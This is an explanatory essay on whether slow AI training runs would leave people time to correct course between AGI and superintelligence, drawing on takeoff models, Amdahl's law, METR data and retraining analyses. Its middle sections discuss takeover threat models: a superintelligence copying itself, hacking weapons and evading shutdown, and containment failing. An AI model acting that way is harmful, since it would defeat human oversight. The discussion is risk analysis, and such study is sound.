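# Would Slow Training Leave Time to Correct Course Between AGI and Superintelligence?

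## Training, copying and the path from AGI to superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Researchers disagree about how much time would pass between the two, and part of the disagreement is about training. Training each stronger system is slow and expensive, and some argue that this would delay progress enough for people to notice trouble and change course. Others reply that developers can copy a finished system immediately, and that many copies working together could amount to a superintelligence without further training.

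### Training a model and running it

Today's leading AI systems, or models, are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training run, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, using thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each batch to make later predictions slightly more accurate. In post-training, developers give the model examples of the conduct they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as writing a program that must pass tests, and the weights are adjusted to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent gain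 in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but developers find it harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Using a trained model is called inference. The weights normally stay fixed, and the computer runs new inputs through them. Per token, this costs somewhat less than training does, but the large difference lies in the number of tokens. By a standard rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token of training text, and inference about two per weight for every token the model reads or writes. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens and then gives it a task that involves 100,000. The number of weights cancels out, and the ratio of the two costs is

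(6 × 15 trillion) ÷ (2 × 100,000) = 450 million.

Training the model took as much computation as 450 million such tasks. This estimate leaves out post-training, and long tasks can use many times more tokens, but even with both corrections, training takes far more computation than a single task. The training also only has to be done once. The weights are a file, so a developer with spare chips can load them again and run another copy with exactly the same abilities.

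Developers can make some improvements to an existing model through further post-training, but a new architecture or a new way of pretraining generally requires a fresh training run. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the computing power used in the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Over the same period, the computation needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year because researchers found more efficient algorithms. Multiplying the yearly gains from better hardware (1.5 times), higher spending (2.5) and better algorithms (3) gives roughly 11, which the report rounds down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Mostly human researchers were in charge during this growth, and the question for the period after AGI is whether the pace will change when they no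 longer are.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The time between AGI and superintelligence is called the takeoff period. Its length depends partly on events and partly on how an author defines the two terms.

Genewein and colleagues define AGI as matching the median human on most cognitive tasks, a lower bar than the level of a skilled professional. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, requires a system that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Such differences can move a forecast by decades. In a survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. The survey answers are from 2023 and are weak evidence about the outlook now, but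 the 69-year gap between two similar-sounding descriptions is a reason for caution when comparing forecasts.

Definitions of superintelligence vary just as much. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), compared a superintelligence with humans in general. Genewein and colleagues require much more: it must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts have only the technology of 2010, so they cannot win by first building a superintelligence. A system that equalled human experts in every field would fall between the two definitions. An author who compares AI with individuals will therefore record a shorter takeoff than one who compares it with whole research fields, even if both watch the same events. The recorded length also depends on whether a group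 of cooperating systems can count as one superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues allow.

Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to build new institutions and try them out. A moderate one lasts months or years. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, which leaves people almost no chance to deliberate. If every step beyond AGI needs a training run of several weeks, a fast takeoff cannot happen by that route, because the first run would outlast it. Slow training would not rule out a moderate takeoff, or a fast one by a route that needs no new run.

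### AI systems that do AI research

Most accounts of a short takeoff rely on recursive improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an intelligence explosion. The code that runs a neural network is fairly short, and the network's abilities lie in billions of weights that no one knows how to improve much by hand. The common picture of a single program that rewrites its own code as it runs therefore fits neural networks poorly.

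A more realistic picture is an AI company whose research staff consists of AI systems. Many copies of a model propose changes to the architecture, write training code, run small experiments, read the results and produce training data. This work yields a better training recipe. A training run then uses the recipe to produce a successor, which takes over the research. Weaker versions of this loop don't require full automation. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already help create or select the data that developers use to train the next generation.

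The possible consequences depend on the kind of growth. In exponential growth the rate is constant, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the quantity itself. The simplest case is

dx/dt = kx², with the solution x(t) = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t),

where x is the level of AI capability, x₀ its starting value and k a constant. Each doubling now takes half as long as the previous one. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 6, then 3, and the whole infinite series fits into 24 months. No physical process can follow the equation to its end. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend the curve into an S-shape well before that, though they say no one knows where the bend will come in the automation of AI research.

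Training time is one candidate for such a friction. Suppose each doubling requires a new model, and each new model takes three months to train. Doubling times can then fall from 12 months to 6 and then to a little over 3, but no further, however quickly the AI researchers work out their designs. The explosion becomes ordinary exponential growth with a doubling every three months or so, which is still very fast. This result assumes that capability grows only when the weights change, and that each training run delivers only a fixed gain. But AI researchers with months to prepare might put several doublings' worth of ideas into a single model.

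### Both arguments in Ngo's report of 2020

The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out both sides of the dispute in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). He expected AGI to lead to superintelligence and discussed three ways this could happen: copying AGIs so that they work together, AIs learning from one another as people do through culture, and recursive improvement, in which AIs improve the process that trains them.

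Ngo's point about recursive improvement is now the case for a slower takeoff. An AGI might design improvements quickly, but someone has to retrain a model before they do any good, and a shortage of computing power may delay that. His remarks on duplication suggest a faster takeoff. Once one AGI exists, its developers can make many copies, and a group of them could be superintelligent even if no member is.

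The retraining argument concerns how soon developers can get better weights, and the duplication argument concerns how much they can do with the weights they have, so both can be true. Slow training would delay better weights but would not limit what developers can do with the existing ones. It would also lengthen the period in which a large population of identical AGIs is the most capable thing in existence, and those AGIs would be working during the next training run.

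Later work still includes both routes. Genewein and colleagues list four possible pathways to superintelligence: large collectives of AI agents, recursive improvement, further scaling and new paradigms in AI. They also strengthen the case for copying by pointing out that a computer can duplicate an AI system's memory state as well as its weights. A developer could therefore take an instance that has spent months on a project and start a thousand more with the same experience, which an employer can't do with an experienced engineer.

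### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most widely used yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, its staff pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run AI models on the same tasks and fit a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

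In March 2025 Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this had doubled every seven months since 2019. By November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, doubling about every 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks, but they are weaker on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. There are signs of improvement here as well. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives a looser figure for the horizon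 but adds that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

The growth rate of these time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans included. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician William Fithian (2026), found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and clearly specified. *The Most Important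 Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on real work inside two AI companies, and found that the extrapolated horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An AI with a 27-hour horizon is therefore still far from being able to take over whatever three-day job it is given.

Recursive improvement has nonetheless begun. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explaining most of the increase. Outsiders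 cannot check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If it is right, AI systems that still fall short of AGI have already helped to double the pace of progress at Anthropic, even though it has to train its models like any other company.

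## What a window for course correction requires

Slow training has not kept Anthropic at its old pace, and it would give people a chance to correct course only if several other things were also true. The window for course correction is the part of the takeoff period in which people can recognise a problem, decide what to do and still act effectively. The argument that slow training would provide such a window has four premises:

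1. Some step in building stronger AI takes a long time, and AI labour cannot shorten it much.
2. Every route from AGI to superintelligence passes through that step.
3. In the meantime, people can recognise danger and still have the power to act.
4. Those who have that power use it in time.

Each premise can fail separately. The first fails if someone finds a much faster way to train models. The second fails if there is even one way around the slow step, such as many copies of an AGI working together. The third fails if a dangerous system looks safe in every test, or if it has already gained control of things people would need in order to stop it. The fourth fails if people see the danger and could stop it, but are still arguing when the available months run out.

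### The slowest unavoidable step

The term "rate-limiting step" comes from chemistry, where it means the step that sets the pace of a reaction. In general, it is the slowest of the steps that every route to a result must include, so a slow step that developers can skip does not set the pace.

Suppose an AI company spends 12 months on research for each new model and 3 months on training it. Research is the rate-limiting step of this 15-month cycle. AI systems then take over the research and do it ten times faster, in 1.2 months. The cycle now takes 4.2 months, so the company is 15 ÷ 4.2 = 3.6 times faster, well short of ten, and training has become the rate-limiting step. Even infinitely fast research would leave the 3 months of training, so the speed-up can never exceed 15 ÷ 3 = 5. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers that split a job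 among many processors:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work AI can accelerate (0.8 in the example), k is how many times faster that work becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole cycle. Companies can also overlap the two steps by researching the next model while the current one trains. A new model would then appear every 12 months at first, and every 3 months once research became ten times faster, because training would still take 3 months.

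The law limits how often new models appear, but not how much better each one is. In this example, training alone takes 12 months if superintelligence is four model generations beyond AGI, but only 3 if it is one generation beyond. Better researchers might therefore shorten the takeoff by needing fewer training runs.

AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, has prompted a dispute over how far such limits apply. Its forecasters estimated that people would need well over a century to reach superintelligence without AI help or additional computing power. They then assumed that AI would speed up the work 5-fold once it could outperform the best human programmers, 250-fold once it was vastly better than the best human researchers, and 2,000-fold at superintelligence. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such speed-ups require almost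 every detail of AI research to become faster. In the 15-month cycle above, a 250-fold speed-up would leave less than two days for everything that AI could not accelerate. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that the scenario's multipliers include the time it takes to train the AIs, so training would have to become faster too.

The forecasters had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that an AI with excellent judgment about which experiments to run could more than double the pace of progress, even if each experiment took as long as before. One of them replied in the comments that the forecast already allowed for bottlenecks, and the essayist admitted misreading its milestones. The forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" must match or beat the best people at nearly everything the job involves, so no weak skill remains to hold it back. That is a good answer to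 worries about uneven abilities, but a less complete one to worries about training time, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for each run to finish and can only hope to need fewer runs.

Progress might also slow down without any fixed wait. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models how recursive improvement could weaken if human labour, data, or computing power for experiments, inference or training ran short, or if new ideas became harder to find. Fully automating research would therefore not guarantee an explosion. The paper roughly calculates that progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. It estimates that the actual productivity gain per point has been about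 9% since coding agents arrived, and is rising. This gives some reason to expect a bottleneck today, but the estimate relies on engineers' reported productivity and may not hold for an AGI.

### Calendar time and AI work

Parliaments and company boards work in calendar time, but AI systems can do far more in the same number of months because they can run faster than people and in many copies. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* separates these two effects by describing an imaginary AI lab with fewer researchers and less time than today's labs, but the same total computing power. Anyone who expects that lab to make much less progress should also expect a lab with a huge, fast automated workforce to make much more.

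If 10,000 copies of an AGI each worked at ten times human speed during a three-month training run, each would complete two and a half years of work by human standards, and together they would complete 25,000 years' worth. The number of copies and their speed are only illustrative, but *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* explains that the chips used for training could themselves run a great deal of AI labour. The combined total overstates what the copies could achieve because, as Trammell (2026) observes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, two research teams that make the same discovery are hardly more useful than one. If each idea depends on the one before, adding copies helps less than making each copy faster.

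*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) takes this point further and treats original insight as the slow step. If 90% of scientific work is routine and the other 10% consists of insights that must come one after another, Amdahl's law caps the speedup from automating the routine part at tenfold. But an AI that thinks 100 times faster than a human researcher could fit a year of these insights into less than four days. People would see the takeoff happen almost at once, even though it would be slow from the AI's perspective.

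A window for course correction exists only if the slow step takes a lot of calendar time. Training meets this condition as long as chips need weeks or months to do the calculations, and some experiments meet it too. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that digital researchers would have to wait for the results of larger and larger experiments, however fast they thought. During that wait, existing AGIs might do some safety research that people could use if they had reason to trust it.

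### Where the slow step lies

A slow step may come before AGI, between AGI and superintelligence, or after superintelligence. Only one that comes between them lengthens the takeoff period.

Suppose AGI would arrive in 2030 and superintelligence in 2032. If a difficult training problem delays AGI by five years and nothing else changes, the dates become 2035 and 2037. People would have five more years to prepare, which could be very valuable, but they would still have only two years between AGI and superintelligence. They would also have no AGI to study during the extra five years, so they may prepare for the wrong problems.

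A delay before AGI could even make the takeoff shorter. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon than if it comes late. One reason appears in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), which cites earlier suggestions that an AI built sooner would have slower hardware and less advanced programming tools, but notes that its designers would also have had less time to make it safe. Whether the delay helps on balance therefore depends on how people use the time and how much spare hardware accumulates.

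The slow step after AGI could be an invention rather than a training run. In *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, AI systems that reason quickly but learn slowly arrive between 2028 and 2032. They lack an efficient way to learn from experience as they work, and they are not much better than people at inventing one. Nothing substantially new might then appear until 2040 or 2050, but the essay also allows that the missing invention could come at any time. People waiting for it could not know how much time they had left to correct course, whereas a long training run has a predictable minimum length.

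For slow training to leave time to correct course, every route from AGI to superintelligence must also require it. Genewein and colleagues expect progress along their four pathways to happen in parallel, with advances on one helping the others. They find it hard to deny that millions or billions of much faster copies of existing AGIs would amount to a step from AGI to superintelligence, and adding copies requires no new training run.

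*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a paper by the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops: AI improves software, designs better chips, or helps to manufacture more of them. Each loop has a longer time lag than the one before. If software improvements alone were too weak to produce an explosion, chip design and manufacturing might still produce one later. A software bottleneck would then lengthen the takeoff without preventing it.

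Building factories, robots or power stations might still be slow after superintelligence. That could delay the harm a superintelligence does in the physical world, and it would certainly delay many of the economic benefits. But the takeoff would already be over, and people would have to use the extra time against a system far better than them at planning and persuasion.

### Checkpoints for intervention

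Some critics of AI risk expect people to have several chances to stop a dangerous superintelligence. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this "checkpoints for intervention" argument from statements in the media and elsewhere. The argument is that a superintelligence can threaten humanity only after the world has passed several checkpoints, and that people can intervene at any of them, so humans can prevent the catastrophe by making appropriate decisions. The checkpoints include the decision to build the superintelligence, the surrender of the resources it needs, the creation of a fully automated economy, the decision to give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and the opportunity to shut it down.

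The argument has drawn on the psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer, which was not to build one. It has also drawn on Blake Richards and colleagues' point that a superintelligence would at first depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and would have reason to keep them alive. Another source is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was trying to wipe them out, and respond by turning off the computers. He has since expressed concern about existential risk from AI, mainly through malicious use.

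Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoints after superintelligence unconvincing. By definition, such a system would be far better than people at strategy and manipulation. It could earn money in financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. They do not show that it would succeed at all this, and the physical dependence that Richards and colleagues describe might last for years. But a plan that relies on outwitting a superintelligence is a poor one, and those who propose it should have to show that it would work.

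They think the decision whether to build a superintelligence is a more promising checkpoint. But this assumes that people can recognise when they are about to build something dangerous and that they will cooperate to prevent anyone from building it. New abilities have sometimes surprised developers, and methods for interpreting a model's inner workings can yield plausible but false explanations. Competition gives companies a reason to play down the danger.

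This analysis separates checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, but leaves out how the situation changes during the takeoff. Several of the later checkpoints would be stronger if people reached them earlier. For example, refusing an AGI access to weapons, or keeping the ability to cut its power, is a more credible safeguard while the system is still roughly at human level. Slow training could help by prolonging that stage. Each new training run would also be a natural point to decide whether to continue, if the dangerous step required a new run.

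### Takeoff limits and containment

Barrett and Baum present the possible failures as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. At the top is a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has gained enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Six conditions must all hold for it to occur:

- A takeoff to superintelligence is possible.
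- Someone builds a "seed AI", one that can begin to improve itself.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the superintelligence from acting on its unsafe goals.

Containment in this model consists of two barriers. Takeoff limits keep an AI from becoming superintelligent, and further measures keep a superintelligence from gaining a decisive advantage. Barrett and Baum first write that containment fails if either barrier fails, but then write that both must fail. The second version must be the right one, because a superintelligence can gain a decisive advantage only if the takeoff limits fail to prevent it from arising and the further measures fail to contain it. If each barrier independently had an even chance of failing, both would fail in a quarter of cases, while at least one would fail in three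 quarters. The failures are unlikely to be independent, however, since a sudden takeoff would also leave less time to prepare the further measures.

The tree divides takeoffs into hard ones, which happen too quickly for people to intervene, and soft ones, which allow significant intervention. Either kind could come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Slow training would make a soft takeoff more likely wherever progress depended on new training runs, and this could help at two points in the tree. People might limit the takeoff as it happened, and might use reward and punishment to correct the AI's goals as it developed. Some researchers have proposed the second approach, which is possible only in a soft takeoff.

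The definition of a soft takeoff assumes much of what the window argument has to prove. A takeoff could last for years and still offer no opportunity to intervene if a company kept it secret or people had already lost control of the systems involved. The model is also purely logical, with no estimates of how likely any failure is. It identifies where more time might matter, but gives no reason to think that people would have that time or use it well.

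### Seeing the danger and acting on it

Experts disagree about whether a takeoff would be visible. Sarma and colleagues describe one group that expects each improvement to have noticeable effects before the next major advance, and another that expects AI systems to automate research inside a few companies and improve there faster than outsiders can follow. A third group expects persistent bottlenecks, with perhaps a decade or more between AI that can fully automate research and superintelligence. The most useful evidence, such as companies' internal records of how much research AI does, is mostly private. A government could therefore have almost no warning of a slow takeoff, even if a company's staff saw it coming months ahead.

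The same disagreement appears in public debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract and compare arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers the catastrophic risks manageable, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. The comparison reconstructs only what the two said in separate interviews, but the possibility of recovery matters for any window for course correction, because people can learn from a mistake and fix it only if they survive it with enough control left to act.

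Slow improvement of the weights does not guarantee such control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare what AI systems can do with the ability of developers, governments and institutions to understand, monitor and stop them. They do not say how to measure this gap, but they point out that even a constant gap may be unsafe. During the months of a training run, the most capable finished model might remain unchanged while companies gave its copies access to increasingly important systems. People would then be less able to intervene, even though no copy had become more intelligent.

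Even if people can see and control a danger, they still have to decide to act, and that decision might itself create the delay. Genewein and colleagues list a deliberate slowdown, perhaps after an accident or a public backlash, as a possible bottleneck on the way to superintelligence. They add that economic pressure and international competition might override it, especially without effective global oversight. Swoboda and colleagues are pessimistic for similar reasons, and note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

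The timing of a training run matters as much as the total length of the takeoff. Suppose a takeoff lasts 12 months, convincing evidence of danger appears at the end of the fourth month, and people lose the ability to stop the system at the end of the ninth. The window is five months long. If people need two months to check the evidence, three to agree on a response and one to carry it out, they are a month too late. An additional three-month training run before the evidence appears would lengthen the takeoff to 15 months, but they would still be a month too late. If the same run came between the evidence and the loss of control, they would have eight months, two more than they need.

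## How long training a new model takes

The argument that there will be time to correct course between AGI and superintelligence depends on a slow step that AI labour cannot shorten much, and training is the step usually proposed. Developers of leading models rarely publish how long their training runs last. Outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months, according to the LessWrong forum contributor gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*.

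Training runs used to be much shorter. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture behind today's language models, reported training a model in 12 hours on 8 chips. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, for about two months on around 16,000 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 leading language models released after 2020. It estimates growth of 1.2-fold a year for notable AI models of every kind since 2010. Training runs therefore became longer over the years in which AI improved most, but developers chose this and could choose differently.

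### The longest run worth doing

A developer who starts a run today commits to today's algorithms and, for the most part, today's chips. One who waits gets better ones but has less time before a given deadline. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out the best compromise. If efficiency grows at a continuous rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at the deadline T achieves an amount of effective computation proportional to

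F(S) = e^(gS) × (T − S).

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives T − S = 1/g. Anyone who trains for longer than 1/g will lose to a rival who started later with better technology. If only chips improve, at a rate of 0.28 a year, the longest useful run is 3.6 years. Adding better algorithms, which improve at 0.54 a year, shortens this to 1.2 years.

The 2022 figure for algorithms came from image-recognition models and was probably too low. Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and the price-performance of chips 1.35-fold, so the longest useful run is

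12 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 8.6 months,

with a 90% interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which a developer with a growing budget keeps buying chips and adds them in the middle of the run. With their older growth rates, it gives 10.2 months.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that training runs will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, though its interval extends to September 2029. The median looks early, because if the largest runs take three to four months now and keep getting 1.4 times longer each year, they will not reach the limit before 2029.

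Under this formula, faster progress after AGI would make the best run shorter. If algorithms improved twice as fast as Epoch AI estimates, the longest useful run would fall to 4.8 months, and at ten times the estimated speed it would be about one month. A company that kept to its old schedule would then finish each run with an outdated model. Today's runs would exceed the limit only once algorithms improved nearly three times as fast as Epoch AI estimates. This may be why developers have not yet shortened their runs, even though AI already speeds up their research.

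### How short a run could be

The formula sets a maximum training time but no minimum. To train the same model in less time, a developer can use more chips or find a way to need less computation. Adding chips helps only up to a point. In each training step, every chip processes its share of a batch of text, and the chips must then exchange results to update the weights together before the next step can begin. Doubling the number of chips halves the calculation each chip does but not the exchange, and more data has to move between chips every second.

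A large run might make a million such updates. That allows nearly eight seconds for each update over 90 days, less than a second over nine days, and less than a tenth of a second over one day. Developers can make fewer updates with larger batches, but beyond a certain size, a larger batch improves each update very little. Breakdowns also become more frequent as clusters grow. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of OPT, an earlier Meta model, whose developers could not keep 128 machines training for more than a day or two without a failure.

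These obstacles would matter greatly for a run of a few hours but much less for one of a few weeks. Whether a developer can finish training in a few weeks depends mostly on how many chips it can use at once. Sevilla and colleagues point out that companies that rent their chips already have an incentive to wait and then train briefly on many more of them.

### Davidson's two models of retraining

The researcher Tom Davidson asked how much retraining would delay a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace while the stock of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Davidson calls a rough research note, contains two very different answers.

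The theoretical answer starts from an economic growth model without retraining. Davidson estimates that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. If this number is N, and the first doubling would take a time T at the starting pace, progress becomes infinitely fast after

∫₀^∞ T × 2^(−n/N) dn = NT / ln 2,

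where n counts the doublings so far. Real progress would run into some other limit first.

Retraining adds a second step to the cycle, and the pace of the whole cycle doubles only if both steps take half as long. A developer can halve the training time by using one doubling of software efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computation, rather than a better one with the same computation. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings of software instead of five, and the explosion takes 20% longer. It still accelerates, because the training runs get shorter too. Retraining makes more difference to an extremely rapid explosion. If a single doubling of software were otherwise enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number to two and make the explosion last twice as long.

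This result depends on two assumptions, one that may overstate the delay and one that may understate it. First, Davidson assumes that no research happens during a training run. Companies do both at once, so the delay could be less than 20%. Second, he assumes that developers can spread training over their chips well enough to keep shortening it. By the time the pace has doubled six times, a 90-day run has to finish in about a day and a half. Some efficiency gains would help by letting a model learn from fewer updates. Others reduce the computation each update needs but not the number of updates, so communication between chips takes up a growing share of the time. Davidson accepts that retraining could slow the explosion much more if runs stopped getting shorter.

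Davidson's other answer comes from a spreadsheet. In it, a developer has just spent 100 days training an AGI, and algorithms now double in efficiency roughly every month, about ten times as fast as in 2025. From then on, half of the training chips do research and the other half continue training. For comparison, he ran a version in which all the chips do research and every improvement takes effect immediately. He also repeated the exercise for an AGI that took 30 days to train. The table gives the number of months until capabilities become infinite in the model. The faster cases also start with a shorter doubling time.

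| Software doublings that double the pace | No retraining | 30-day first run | 100-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | not given | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining roughly triples the length of the explosion. Progress is slow at first because new training adds to the 100 days already done with worse algorithms and takes a while to outweigh them. Effective training compute grows 1.6-fold in the first 60 days and 2.5-fold in the first 100, but 13-fold in the first 200. New training outweighs a 30-day first run more easily.

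Part of the delay comes from giving half of the chips to training, which slows research, rather than from waiting for a run to finish. This alone would about double the length of the explosion, and it accounts for nearly all of the delay in the two slower cases with a 30-day run. The spreadsheet treats retraining as a continuation of the old run, although the note's title refers to training from scratch. Davidson mentions that another researcher, Ege Erdil, built a version in which each new model starts from scratch.

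The answers of 20% and threefold differ because they are based on different assumptions about how automation arrives. In the theoretical model, AI takes over research gradually and developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, so runs are already short by the time progress is ten times faster. In the spreadsheet, full automation arrives suddenly, when a run still takes about three months.

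Events since the note appeared partly support each story. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, interprets evidence from Anthropic as showing that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of research, which suggests gradual automation. But training runs have not become shorter, although the theoretical model predicts that they should. A company could therefore reach full automation gradually while still training for 100 days at a time, and would then have a strong reason to shorten its runs. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every month, the formula puts the longest useful run at about six weeks. That is between the spreadsheet's two starting points and closer to the shorter one, so a plausible figure for the case with three doublings is somewhat more than 10 months, compared with 5 without retraining.

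Superintelligence would arrive before capabilities became infinite, so people would have less time than these totals. Retraining also adds the least time, only two or three months, in the fastest case, where people would need extra time most.

### The pretraining-loss data

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, contains rare measurements from inside a leading company. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict data. He therefore proposes tracking progress by how well models predict data after pretraining, before any later training.

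The measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and one looks up the probability p that it gave to the fourth. Doing this for every token in a text of n tokens and averaging gives

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p.

OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. A lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before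 the change and about 17% a year after it.

None of this shows how long the runs took. The chart gives dates, not training times, and Raschka wished it also showed computing power. Larger clusters, better algorithms, better data or longer runs could each have lowered the loss. In gw's undramatic explanation, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. Five or six months passed between the first model to benefit and GPT-6.2, enough time for one or more runs of the usual three to four months, possibly overlapping.

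On that account, runs did not have to become shorter for progress to become much faster, because each run delivered more. It also suggests that the surge may fade once OpenAI has used up its backlog. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Pachocki expects otherwise and thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries.

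The size of the break is uncertain. Only a few of the 13 models came after it, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Two broader indices of AI capability show no such break, so a sevenfold acceleration in loss does not amount to a sevenfold acceleration in what AI can do. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

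### Improving a model without pretraining it again

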